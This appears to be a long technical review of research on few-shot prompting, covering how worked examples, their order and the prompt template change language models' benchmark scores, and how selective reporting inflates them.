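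The study's error counts show that the examples affected LLaMA3.1-8B's answers, so "ignore" is too strong. The model got 183 GSM8K questions wrong with no examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 questions were in both groups. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a model that ignored the examples would have made the same mistakes both times. The difference in errors doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the examples, since almost any change to a prompt can change borderline answers. Because so many answers changed, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about one percentage point, and a real gain or loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed.

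Weaker and older models were an exception. LLaMA3.2-1B, LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B all improved significantly with examples under the corrected scorer, while LLaMA3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without them. Size alone cannot explain this, since LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B are larger than the two models that did best without examples. Cheng and colleagues think the examples supply intermediate steps that the weaker models struggle to produce. Older models may also be less reliable at boxing an answer when told to, which would mean that part of their gain again came from formatting.

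### Solutions written by stronger models

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the usual examples are too simple for a good model by replacing them with solutions from two stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1. R1's solutions were much longer, so the researchers used at most four of them in a prompt. In one, about two people assembling a 360-piece puzzle, R1 adds their speeds of four and two pieces a minute and gets one hour, but partway through it checks that it has read the question correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether Qwen2.5 models would pick up this self-reflection.

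Models generally scored higher with the new examples than with the eight traditional ones, and occasionally higher than with none. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, did better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max in the prompt than it did zero-shot. Overall, though, zero-shot prompts worked about as well with far less text. The researchers concluded that the models had not acquired self-reflection.

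The evidence for that conclusion is indirect because the test measured only accuracy. A model could start checking its work and still get the same number of questions right, especially on GSM8K, where it makes few mistakes to catch. Counting how often the models reconsidered a step would have tested the claim directly. The results show that any checking habit the models picked up did little to improve accuracy on these problems.

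### Dataset solutions and a model's own solutions

Pushkin and colleagues tested whether the style of the examples matters. They drew worked examples at random from GSM8K's training set, sometimes adding an instruction about the answer format. In other tests they used solutions the tested model had written itself, either from the bare problem or after the cue "Let's think step by step", and kept only those with the correct final answer. Each score is the average of ten runs with different random examples.

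With no examples, Mathstral scored 83.8% on the bare question and 86.1% with the cue. Qwen scored 88.6% and 90.9%, and Llama 67.3% and 81.4%. The table shows the percentage scores with examples. "Rule" means the search for four hash signs, and "asked again" means that the model restated its answer, as the models also did in the last two columns.

| Model, number of examples | Dataset, rule | Dataset, asked again | Dataset + instruction, rule | Dataset + instruction, asked again | Own solutions | Own solutions, with cue |
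|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral, 1 | 60.8 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| Mathstral, 2 | 71.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 82.9 | 84.8 |
| Mathstral, 4 | 72.0 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 83.0 | 85.5 |
| Mathstral, 8 | 73.0 | 73.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 83.3 | 85.5 |
| Mathstral, 16 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.5 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| Qwen, 1 | 3.0 | 86.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 89.5 | 91.1 |
| Qwen, 2 | 14.7 | 85.8 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
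| Qwen, 4 | 52.8 | 87.6 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Qwen, 8 | 72.9 | 86.4 | 82.5 | 82.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 |
| Qwen, 16 | 81.1 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama, 1 | 10.6 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 79.6 | 75.8 | 81.1 |
| Llama, 2 | 51.6 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 80.3 | 76.9 | 81.9 |
| Llama, 4 | 72.9 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Llama, 8 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 79.3 | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Llama, 16 | 78.8 | 79.3 | 78.9 | 79.1 | 72.8 | 84.4 |

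Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset, almost ten points below its score without examples. Failures in answer extraction cannot explain the drop, because nearly all its answers could be extracted. When the examples were its own solutions instead, its score recovered to between 81.6% and 83.6%. The developer's official few-shot score is 77.1%, which Pushkin and colleagues could not reproduce, and even that is well below the model's score without examples.

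Llama showed the reverse pattern, with dataset examples helping about as much as the cue alone. Solutions it wrote from the problem alone helped less, possibly because it doesn't always write good ones. Using sixteen solutions it wrote after the cue as examples gave its best score, 84.4%.

Qwen's loss is smaller than Pushkin and colleagues suggest. Their text gives its highest score with dataset examples as 83.4%, but their table includes a score of 87.6%, with four examples and a restated answer. The 83.4% figure is the best score in the column that combines the format instruction with the rule-based scorer. Compared with the bare question, the best set of dataset examples therefore lowered Qwen's score by 1.0 point, not 5.2, and a one-point difference on 1,319 questions may be due to chance.

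### Guidance and distraction

Pushkin and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. Worked examples guide a model to write out its steps, but they also distract it by pushing it to adopt an unfamiliar style, follow a format and take account of unrelated problems. A model that already writes good steps gains little from the guidance but is still distracted.

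The pattern across models fits this explanation. Examples help Llama, which sometimes gives an answer before working it out, and hurt Mathstral, which reliably writes out its steps. Using examples in Mathstral's own style instead of the dataset's removes most of the loss. Qwen's results provide further evidence that does not depend on unreadable answers. Adding the format instruction to dataset examples lowered Qwen's score by 1.8 to 4.8 points even when it restated its answers afterwards, so following the format seems to have hurt the solutions themselves. But the same instruction slightly helped Mathstral, so this harm is not general.

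When Mathstral restated its answers, it scored 72.2% with one dataset example and 72.3% with sixteen, so the whole loss came with the first example. If unrelated problems in the prompt were the main distraction, sixteen would probably do more harm than one. The loss looks more like the result of a switch to a different way of writing solutions. Such a change in which method the model favors can lower accuracy without removing any ability.

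The switch may be harmful because GSM8K's solutions are short, and a model that imitates them may skip steps it would otherwise have written. Mathstral's solutions differ from the dataset's in both style and detail, so this experiment cannot separate their effects. Testing longer solutions written in the dataset's style would help.

Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives some support to the length explanation. The developers varied the length of the worked solutions in prompts for several base models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Longer solutions generally raised scores, though the effect varied by model. On harder problems, they found that examples could limit how long a model reasoned, so they used none.

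The same report shows that some models still need examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base scored 80.7% on MATH-500 with long worked examples, but stayed close to zero on harder mathematics and programming tests in every zero-shot setting the developers tried. Part of that gap comes from the harder problems. But two other base models, one of them much smaller, did well on the same tests without examples, so the near-zero scores probably reflect how this model responds to a problem without examples more than its mathematical ability.

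### Examples that show only the answer

Answers-only examples are an extreme case of a short solution style, and their effect depends on what the model would have done without them. Ariel and colleagues measured this with 29 instruction-tuned models of up to 35 billion parameters. They obtained direct answers in two ways. They either told the model to give only its final answer, or wrote the opening of the answer box into its reply and stopped it after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason.

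Many models wrote out their working even when told not to. On GSM8K, 43.7% of the answers in the first condition ran past 16 tokens. The researchers had a language model read a sample of these long answers, and it found at least one real reasoning step in 63% of them. Most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

Five answers-only examples cut the share of long answers to 4.0%. Average accuracy fell by 5.67 points when the models were free to write at length, and rose by 2.87 points when they had to answer immediately. The examples therefore appear to have helped slightly with direct answers, perhaps by showing what a final answer should look like, while discouraging reasoning that had improved accuracy. An evaluator who generalized from either test to the other would get the direction of the effect wrong. Which model gained more from the examples also depended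 on the test in 181 of the 406 possible pairs of models.

The potential drop in score can be even larger for more capable models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that Ariel and colleagues ran with its reasoning mode off, gave long answers to 76% of a sample of GSM8K questions when asked for the answer alone. On MATH-500, a step-by-step cue raised its score by only 2.7 points compared with asking for the answer alone, but by 16.0 points compared with making it answer immediately. They did not test it with five-shot prompts, but examples that stopped it from writing out its working could plausibly lower its score by much of that difference.

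### Losses in reasoning models

GSM8K is an easy benchmark, and the models in the studies by Cheng and Pushkin were not trained to reason at length. For models that were, the best-known warning against few-shot prompting comes from Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). They write in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that it "consistently degrades" R1's performance. They give no figures with this statement, and their own results include a three-shot score for R1 on DROP, a reading-comprehension test.

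In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on harder problems. They tested three small Qwen3 models and two models distilled from R1, which means they were trained on reasoning generated by R1. The tests were AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, a retrieval program found the most similar problems in a large collection of problems with long, high-quality solutions generated by R1.

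Accuracy fell for every model on both benchmarks, and fell further with more examples. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16% and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, the drops were 1 to 5% with one example and 4 to 8% with three. Unfamiliar style or short solutions do not easily explain these results, because the examples were long and the distilled models had learned to reason from text in exactly this style.

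Wang and colleagues suggest two other causes: models copy steps from a problem that only looks similar, and they fail to transfer the useful part of its strategy. In one AIME problem, people must choose chairs so that no one has neighbors on both sides. The retrieved example prohibited certain adjacent pairs. The model then solved the AIME problem as if no two people could sit next to each other, which is a stricter condition.

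The illustration of copying is less convincing. In a problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22, the model made the digits in odd positions and the digits in even positions each add up to 18. The figure 18 also appeared in the example, and Wang and colleagues count its use here as a copying error. But divisibility by 11 requires both sums to be 18, because the digits total 36 and the two sums can differ by a multiple of 11 only if they are equal. If the model made an error, it was overlooking that the last digit must be even.

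Removing the examples before the final answer, while keeping the reasoning the model had written with their help, recovered only part of the loss. A longer procedure worked better. The model compared the example with the new problem, wrote down what might carry over, and then solved the problem without seeing the example's solution. This raised the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's AIME score from 42.0% with no examples to 48.0%. However, a majority vote among three ordinary attempts scored 46.7%, so most of the gain may come from the additional computation.

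By contrast, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that worked examples improved most of the distilled R1 models they tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with no examples, 56.7% with one and 43.3% with five. The researchers attribute the gains to less overthinking. This model reconsidered its work, using phrases such as "Wait", an average of 414 times per AIME problem with no examples and fewer than three times with five.

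The zero-shot scores in this study look far too low. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 6.7% on AIME 2024, whereas Wang and colleagues got 42.0% from it on AIME 2025. Even its best score with examples in Ge's study was only 23.3%. Hundreds of reconsiderations on one problem suggest that the model was caught in a loop. Ge and colleagues used a plain "Question:" and "Answer:" layout and always took the most likely next token, and either choice could encourage loops. On GSM8K they also cut outputs off after 2,048 tokens, so a looping model might never reach an answer that the scorer could read.

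One model in the study supports this explanation. The 8-billion-parameter distilled model, which is based on Llama, was prompted with a layout that used "User:" and "Assistant:" instead. With no examples, it reconsidered its work only about 60 times per AIME problem and scored 36.7%, the best zero-shot result in the study. Five examples lowered its AIME score to 23.3% and its GSM8K score from 78.2% to 69.1%, though it gained on two of the other benchmarks. The different base model could also explain these results. Still, the largest gains in the study probably came from examples compensating for a bad prompt, so they are weak evidence of how examples would affect a model that was already working normally.

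Examples also help weaker models and hurt stronger ones outside mathematics, though less regularly. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests conclusions drawn from general statements that allow exceptions. Examples improved Llama 2 Chat 7B by 28.7% and Claude 3 Haiku by 25.1%, made little difference to most high-performing models and lowered Claude 3 Opus by 6.8%. In *Absurd World*, R1 lost up to 12 points, but some ordinary models lost more. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules.

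Strong models can still gain from examples that clarify an unfamiliar task when the models cannot reason in writing. In the fruit-map puzzles of Matsutani and colleagues, Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-6.1-Terra all improved with demonstrations when replies were limited to 16 tokens. These models are already familiar with mathematics problems, so a solved example gives them much less useful information.

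## Choice, order and layout of the examples

Two evaluators can test the same model on the same questions and both report a four-shot score, yet use very different prompts. Each has to pick four examples, put them in one of 24 possible orders, word the labels and decide what separates a question from its answer. Reports often give only the number of examples. With GPT-3 and models of its time, the unreported choices could change a score from no better than guessing to excellent. Later models' scores usually vary less, but often still by as much as the differences evaluators want to measure.

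### The same examples in a different order

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews to label as positive or negative. They drew ten sets of four examples and tried every order of each set. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. In one prompt with two examples, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came first and 51.3% when it came last.

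No order of examples seems to be good in general. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, compared GPT-2 and GPT-3 models with 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. One order scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 but 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. For one set of examples, the rankings of all 24 orders by score had a correlation of only 0.05 between GPT-3 at 2.7 billion and at 175 billion parameters.

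Larger models' scores varied less on easy tasks. On SST-2, the largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, while the 2.7-billion-parameter version averaged 78.0% with a standard deviation of 10.7. But on Subj, a test of telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the largest model averaged 71.2% and still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points. That estimate is rough, because cost limited Lu and colleagues to two sets of examples and 12 orders of each for this model.

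Simple Bayesian inference cannot explain why the order of the examples matters. If each example is independent evidence about the task, the weight on each way of answering depends on the product of the examples' probabilities, which is the same in any order.

### Pull towards certain labels

One cause is that models favour the most frequent label in the prompt. If three of four example reviews are positive, the model tends to call too many test reviews positive. With a single example, it often repeats that example's label, which helps explain why one example can be worse than none. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, the small GPT-3's accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one. The model also repeats example answers on factual questions. After four examples, half of its answers repeated one of the example answers, although a repeat was correct only a quarter of the time.

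The model also favours labels that appear near the end of the prompt, and this can outweigh the effect of how often each label appears. After three positive reviews and one negative, in that order, the model labelled nearly 90% of test reviews negative. On the factual questions, it gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often and the fourth example's answer 16.1 points too often. This bias probably explains why the two-example prompt failed when the negative review came last.

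A model also tends to predict labels that are common words in its training text, with or without examples. On DBPedia, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", though the two topics were equally common in the test.

All these biases shift the model's probabilities towards some labels, and Zhao and colleagues found a way to estimate the shift without more labelled data. They replaced the test question with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and recorded the probability of each label. With one prompt, the model gave this input 61.8% for "Positive" and 38.2% for "Negative". To correct for the shift, they divided the probabilities for each real question by these figures. A review that the model rates 58% positive gets 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for positive and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for negative, so its label changes to negative.

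This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. On AG News, a task of sorting news stories into four topics, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model with four examples rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation across sets of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. The uncorrected scores evidently greatly understated how well the model could tell the topics apart.

The correction also changes how much an example appears to help. On DBPedia, adding one example raised the largest GPT-3's score from 22.0% to 79.3%, a gain of 57.3 points. When both scores were corrected for the model's preference for certain label words, the gain was less than half as large, at 25.6 points (from 59.7% to 85.3%).

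Label bias does not fully explain why the order of examples affects accuracy. Lu and colleagues found that most bad orders led to very lopsided predictions, which is consistent with label bias, but accuracy still varied a lot between orders after they corrected for it. They also found that the best sequence of positive and negative labels differed from model to model. If the only problem were that every model favoured the last label in a similar way, the same sequences should have worked best for all of them.

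### Examples that resemble the question

Many evaluators use a program to find examples similar to each test question. This works well when similar questions tend to have the same label. BANKING77, for instance, sorts messages from bank customers into 77 types. For a message about a lost card, the program will probably find other messages about lost cards. A model's tendency to repeat labels from the prompt then becomes an advantage, because those labels are often right.

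*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the examples most similar to the test question with the least similar ones, averaging over five models. The most similar examples were consistently better on BANKING77, but consistently worse on geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories. Problems with similar wording can need different methods, as with the chair-choosing problem that a model misread in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

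Even on classification tasks, similar examples do not always help. *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared four similar examples with four random ones. On XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, similar examples raised the score of the base model Llama 2 by 6.6 points but that of GPT-4 by only 0.8. On PAWS-X, which tests paraphrase recognition, they lowered GPT-3.5's score by 2.1 points.

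### Labels and separators

The template can matter as much as the examples. *Mind Your Format* (Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin, 2024) varied four parts of the template: the words that introduce the input (such as "text:" or "sentence:"), the wording of the label (such as "sentiment: positive" or "It was positive."), the separator between input and label, and the separator between examples. These choices gave 216 possible templates for SST-2 and 168 for each of three other classification datasets. The paper tested 21 models with up to 70 billion parameters, mostly on ten random templates with each of three random sets of examples.

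Even for the largest models, the standard deviation was as much as 35% of the average score. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by type, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters and four examples averaged 51% with a standard deviation of 6 points, while the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 14. The best templates did not carry over reliably to other models, even in the same family, or to other sets of examples. When Voronov and colleagues averaged over templates, two published methods for choosing examples often did worse than random choice, which suggests that some reported improvements came from a lucky template. The study is less informative about how often examples help, because it left out models that did better without them.

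*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an even larger effect found by Sclar and colleagues, who changed accuracy by up to 76 points by varying separators, capital letters and spacing.

Researchers dispute how much of this sensitivity comes from the models themselves. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 templates. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring methods that compare the probabilities of fixed labels or accept only exact matches. They conclude that modern models are more robust than earlier work suggested. Voronov and colleagues took the label with the highest probability as the model's answer, so their results may overstate the variation in models that write out their answers.

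Strict matching clearly matters in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (Lim and Lim, 2025), which tested 20 instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. The options were labelled with letters, numbers or Roman numerals. Models were instructed to reply with only the label, and any other reply counted as wrong. Average accuracy on MMLU was 63.1% with numbers, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Models often failed to give a valid label. On the harder MMLU-Pro, 98.8% of replies were valid with numbers, but only 51.2% with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals.

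Three examples raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, averaged over the label styles, in 15 of the 20 models and narrowed the gap between label styles in 12. Lim and Lim found no statistically significant gain for any style, but they tested for a consistent change across models, and some individual models changed a great deal. One 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 26.6 points when the options were labelled with letters, as its share of valid replies rose from 15.0% to 79.1%. On the same questions with numbered options, it lost 13.6 points, although nearly all its replies were valid with and without the examples.

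### How much variation remains

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of choice and order separately in 15 models, from small open ones to GPT-5 Nano, by combining ten sets of examples with ten orders on each dataset. On average, changing the set gave a standard deviation of 2.25 points, and changing the order gave 1.97. The gap was wider on GSM8K, at 2.2 points for choice and 1.4 for order. GPT-5 Nano was no steadier than the smaller models, at 2.0 points for choice and 2.3 for order.

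These figures are far below the roughly ten points common for small models in 2021. Part of the remaining variation is there because the test had only 500 questions. If a tenth of the answers were borderline and changed at random with each prompt, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

Adding more examples reduces the effect of order on some tasks and increases it on others. With up to 128 examples, Chung and colleagues found that the spread in results across five random orders stayed low for classification but grew for mathematics and detective stories. The pattern held in both ordinary and reasoning models. They also raised accuracy on one mathematics task by up to 5.4 points by arranging 64 worked examples so that the topic changed gradually.

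Newer models also remain sensitive to the order of material other than examples. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, May 2026) tested 18 multimodal models with the same answer options, passages or images in six different orders. Even the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed its answer at least once on 13.4% of items. Some of those changes would have happened without reordering, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Changed answers can also cancel out in the total score.

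A good template can make examples unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues tested two base models and three chat models on nine datasets in 56 languages. For the chat models, a template that specified the answer format often removed the benefit of examples altogether. They illustrate the formatting problem with a German question about how many companies were listed on a stock exchange. A model without examples might answer "Es waren 374 Firmen gelistet", which is correct, but the reference answer is just "374". The benchmark scores answers by the words they share with the reference, so this one would get about a third of the credit. Either an example or an instruction can show the model that a bare number is enough.

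The results also varied by language, which an average over languages would hide. On PAWS-X, four examples raised Llama 2's accuracy by 2.3 points in Japanese and lowered it by 10.3 points in English.

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) used many more examples. They tested GPT-4o-mini, by then an old model, on 200 questions from each of six datasets covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and facts. The table shows average accuracy.

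| Examples available | All of them in the prompt | The five most similar in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.5% | – |
| 100 | 76.9% | 75.8% |
| 200 | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| 300 | 76.9% | 78.3% |

Five well-matched examples did about as well as 300 fixed ones. On elementary mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.5% with no examples to 66.0% with five chosen from 300 for their similarity to the question. But on BoolQ, where each question comes with the passage that answers it, the best score was 90.0%, with no examples.

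Krazius and colleagues compared the best set-up on each dataset with the second best and found no significant difference. They did not test the prompts with examples against the prompt without them, so the mathematics gain of 23 questions in 200 could well be real. They also used only one set of examples of each size per dataset. If scores vary between sets by about 2 points on each dataset, the average over six datasets varies by about 0.8. The small rise and fall between 100, 200 and 300 examples could easily come from which examples they drew.

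### The best of ten sets

An evaluator who tries several sets of examples and reports only the best will get a higher score, even if all the sets were drawn at random. Suppose scores across sets follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, close to the average that Li and colleagues measured. The best of ten random sets will then score, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 3.1 points.

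| Sets tried | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 24 | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points |

If a developer reports the best result from ten example sets on its own model but tries only one set on a competitor's, two equally good models will seem to differ by about 3.1 points. Comparing a zero-shot prompt, which has no examples to choose from, with the best of ten few-shot prompts also adds about 3.1 points to the demonstration effect, even when examples make no difference on average.

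Some of the winning set's lead may carry over to new questions. Suppose that true differences between sets have a standard deviation of 1.6 points and that luck with the particular test questions has one of 1.2. The combined standard deviation is 2 points, because 1.6² + 1.2² = 2². True differences then make up 64% of the variance, so the winner's lead should shrink from 3.1 points to about 2.0 on new questions. Choosing the set on one group of questions and scoring it on another removes the part due to luck, but the score still describes a well-chosen prompt, and a typical one would do worse.

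### The labelled data behind a few-shot score

Choosing examples this way requires many labelled questions. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) object that researchers who do this claim their model learned from a handful of examples when they used many more to design the prompt. They call this "tuned" few-shot learning, and reserve "true" few-shot learning for cases where the examples in the prompt are the only labelled data. Their criticism applies to GPT-3's original evaluation, in which Brown and colleagues used separate labelled data to compare prompts.

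"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" measured how much performance drops when a prompt template must be chosen using only a few labelled examples. It tested nine models on factual knowledge, with about 12 candidate templates and five labelled examples for each type of fact. Each template was judged by hiding each example in turn and checking how well the model predicted its answer from the other four. Templates chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best one, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average template and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, this method picked the best template 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

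The objection is strongest when a score is meant to predict what a user with five examples can expect, and weaker when the claim is that the model has an ability that some prompt can bring out. Picking one of ten prompts passes on at most 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) of information from the labelled data, far too little to teach a model arithmetic. Even then, a report should count the labelled data used to choose the prompt. Li and colleagues found that about 250 labelled questions were enough to find a near-optimal order, so an eight-shot prompt chosen this way uses about 258 labelled examples.

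Evaluators can also choose an order without labelling more data. Lu and colleagues had the model write its own test inputs and favoured orders that spread its predictions evenly across the labels. On SST-2, this raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, while choosing the best orders with the true labels gave 86.1%. The method relies on the labels being roughly balanced, so it could favour the wrong orders on a task where one label is much more common.

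### Reporting an average over several sets

The simplest remedy is to draw several sets of examples at random, put each in a random order, and report the average score and the spread. If the standard deviation between sets is 2 points, the standard error of the average is about 1.2 points with three sets and 0.6 with ten. These figures cover only the choice of examples, and trying more sets does not remove the uncertainty from the limited number of test questions.

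Suppose a model scores 70.1% with no examples and averages 71.8% over ten sets of examples, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The demonstration effect is then 1.7 points, but an evaluator who reported only the best set would probably claim about 4.8 points.

Using the same random sets of examples for every model makes comparisons fairer, since nobody has tuned the prompt for any one model. A single standard set, such as the five fixed examples per subject in MMLU, prevents evaluators from picking a favourable one. But the standard set may suit one model better than another by chance, and repeated runs with the same set will not reveal this.

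Evaluations need to vary the template as well as the examples, because a hundred sets of examples in one unrepresentative template would give a precise but misleading average. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting results across plausible formats. Voronov and colleagues suggest averaging a model's predictions over several templates, which raised accuracy and made it vary less. However, this measures the accuracy of the combined predictions, which a user who sends one prompt may not get.

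Studies differ in how thoroughly they test the choice and order of examples. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports averages and standard deviations over five runs for two of its three models, and finds the most variation when the examples are random. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026), which studies whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, leaves the order of examples to future work.

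## Rules and checking steps written into worked examples

Two prompts can use the same problems in the same order and still give the model very different information about each one. An example can give a bare answer, or a solution that shows the steps for that one problem. It can state a rule and apply it, so that the reader could follow the same steps on other problems. It can also include a check, a step that tests the result and might find it wrong. Here is one block-stacking problem with all four:

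```
Blocks A, B and C are on the table. Goal: B on A, C on B.

BARE ANSWER
Pick up B, put B on A, pick up C, put C on B.

SOLUTION
A is the bottom block and is already on the table. B goes on A,
so pick up B and put B on A. C goes on B, so pick up C and put
C on B.

A worked example can state a rule and then apply it step by step. In a block-stacking example, the rule is to start from the bottom block, find the block that the goal puts on top of the stack so far, put it there, and repeat until the goal puts nothing on the top block. The stack starts with A. The goal puts B on A, so the solver picks up B and puts it on A. The top block is now B, and the goal puts C on B, so the solver picks up C and puts it on B. The top block is now C, and the goal puts nothing on C, so the solver stops.

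CHECK (can follow any of the three)
The hand is empty and nothing is on B, so picking up B is legal.
With B on A, the hand is empty again and nothing is on C, so
picking up C is legal. At the end B is on A and C is on B, which
matches the goal.
```

The rule works for any number of blocks, so an evaluator can show examples with three blocks and then ask for a stack of ten. A model that has only copied the look of the examples will probably fail at ten.

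### Stacking blocks

The problem above comes from Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research. A hand moves one block at a time, and each move has preconditions. For example, the block must have nothing on top of it. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then leading models. A program checked each plan move by move and accepted it only if every move was legal and the final arrangement matched the goal.

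The study compared five prompts that encourage written steps, from the most general to the narrowest:

- The cue "let's think step by step", with no examples, suits any problem.
- The "progression proof" suits any planning problem in the same formal style. For each move in its examples, it describes the blocks before the move, explains why the preconditions hold, and describes the blocks afterwards.
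- The universal algorithm suits any Blocksworld problem. It puts every block on the table and then builds the goal stacks.
- The stacking procedure suits only problems where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack.
- The alphabetical version suits only stacks in the order A, B, C and so on.

Stechly and colleagues first tested each prompt on the kind of problem it suits and compared it with a prompt containing examples of that kind with only the answers. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

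| Prompt | Test problems | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 270 of any kind | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Step-by-step cue | 270 of any kind | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Answers only | 270 of any kind | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Progression proof | 270 of any kind | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Universal algorithm | 270 of any kind | 12 | 18 | 29 |
| Answers only | 261 single stacks | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Stacking procedure | 261 single stacks | 41 | 25 | 59 |
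| Answers only | 17 alphabetical stacks | 6 | 59 | 6 |
| Alphabetical version | 17 alphabetical stacks | 76 | 100 | 94 |

Narrower prompts did better, but their problems were also easier. To separate the two, the researchers ran most of the prompts on the same 261 single-stack problems:

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19 | 10 | 4 |
| Step-by-step cue | 21 | 10 | 5 |
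| Answers only, general examples | 14 | 16 | 6 |
| Progression proof | 15 | 5 | 7 |
| Universal algorithm | 37 | 37 | 51 |
| Answers only, single-stack examples | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Stacking procedure | 41 | 25 | 59 |

With GPT-4, the universal algorithm scored only 8 points lower than the stacking procedure, and with Claude 3 Opus it scored about 13 points higher. These results don't support Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that only the most specific prompt came close to the full improvement.

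The gap between the universal algorithm and the progression proof is much bigger, although both used the same example problems. The proof explains why each move is legal, while the algorithm shows which move to make next. When ten blocks are lying on the table, picking up any of them is legal, so the preconditions do little to narrow the choice. A procedure therefore seems to have been much more useful here than rules about what is permitted.

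The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test goals ranged from three blocks to 20. Accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew, and the improvement from worked examples faded once the stacks had more than a few blocks. Sampling several plans and taking the most common one lowered the scores. The researchers infer that the models matched patterns in the examples and did not learn a general procedure.

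The alphabetical problems are an exception to the fall. Claude 3 Opus solved all 17, and GPT-4 solved 16. Each height has only one alphabetical goal, so if the 17 problems were all different, they covered nearly every height up to 20. The models could evidently write a long list of legal moves when the next block was always the next letter. Finding the next block in an arbitrary order seems to have been harder.

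### Long plans and partial credit

A fall in accuracy on taller stacks does not by itself show that a model failed to learn the rule. Building a stack of n blocks from the table takes 2(n − 1) moves, and one wrong move spoils the plan. Suppose a model follows the rule at every height but occasionally slips, with the same probability on each move:

| Blocks | Moves | Correct plans if 99% of moves are right | Correct plans if 95% of moves are right |
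|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 10 | 18 | 83% | 40% |
| 20 | 38 | 68% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to try to rule out accumulated slips as the explanation. They asked models to simplify long bracketed expressions in which every intermediate result is a single digit. Such expressions involve only 118 different one-step calculations, and all five models tested got every one right. GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions after seeing worked examples, so the researchers concluded that accumulated slips were not the cause. But solving a long expression also requires finding the right bracket and copying the rest correctly, and errors in those steps could still add up.

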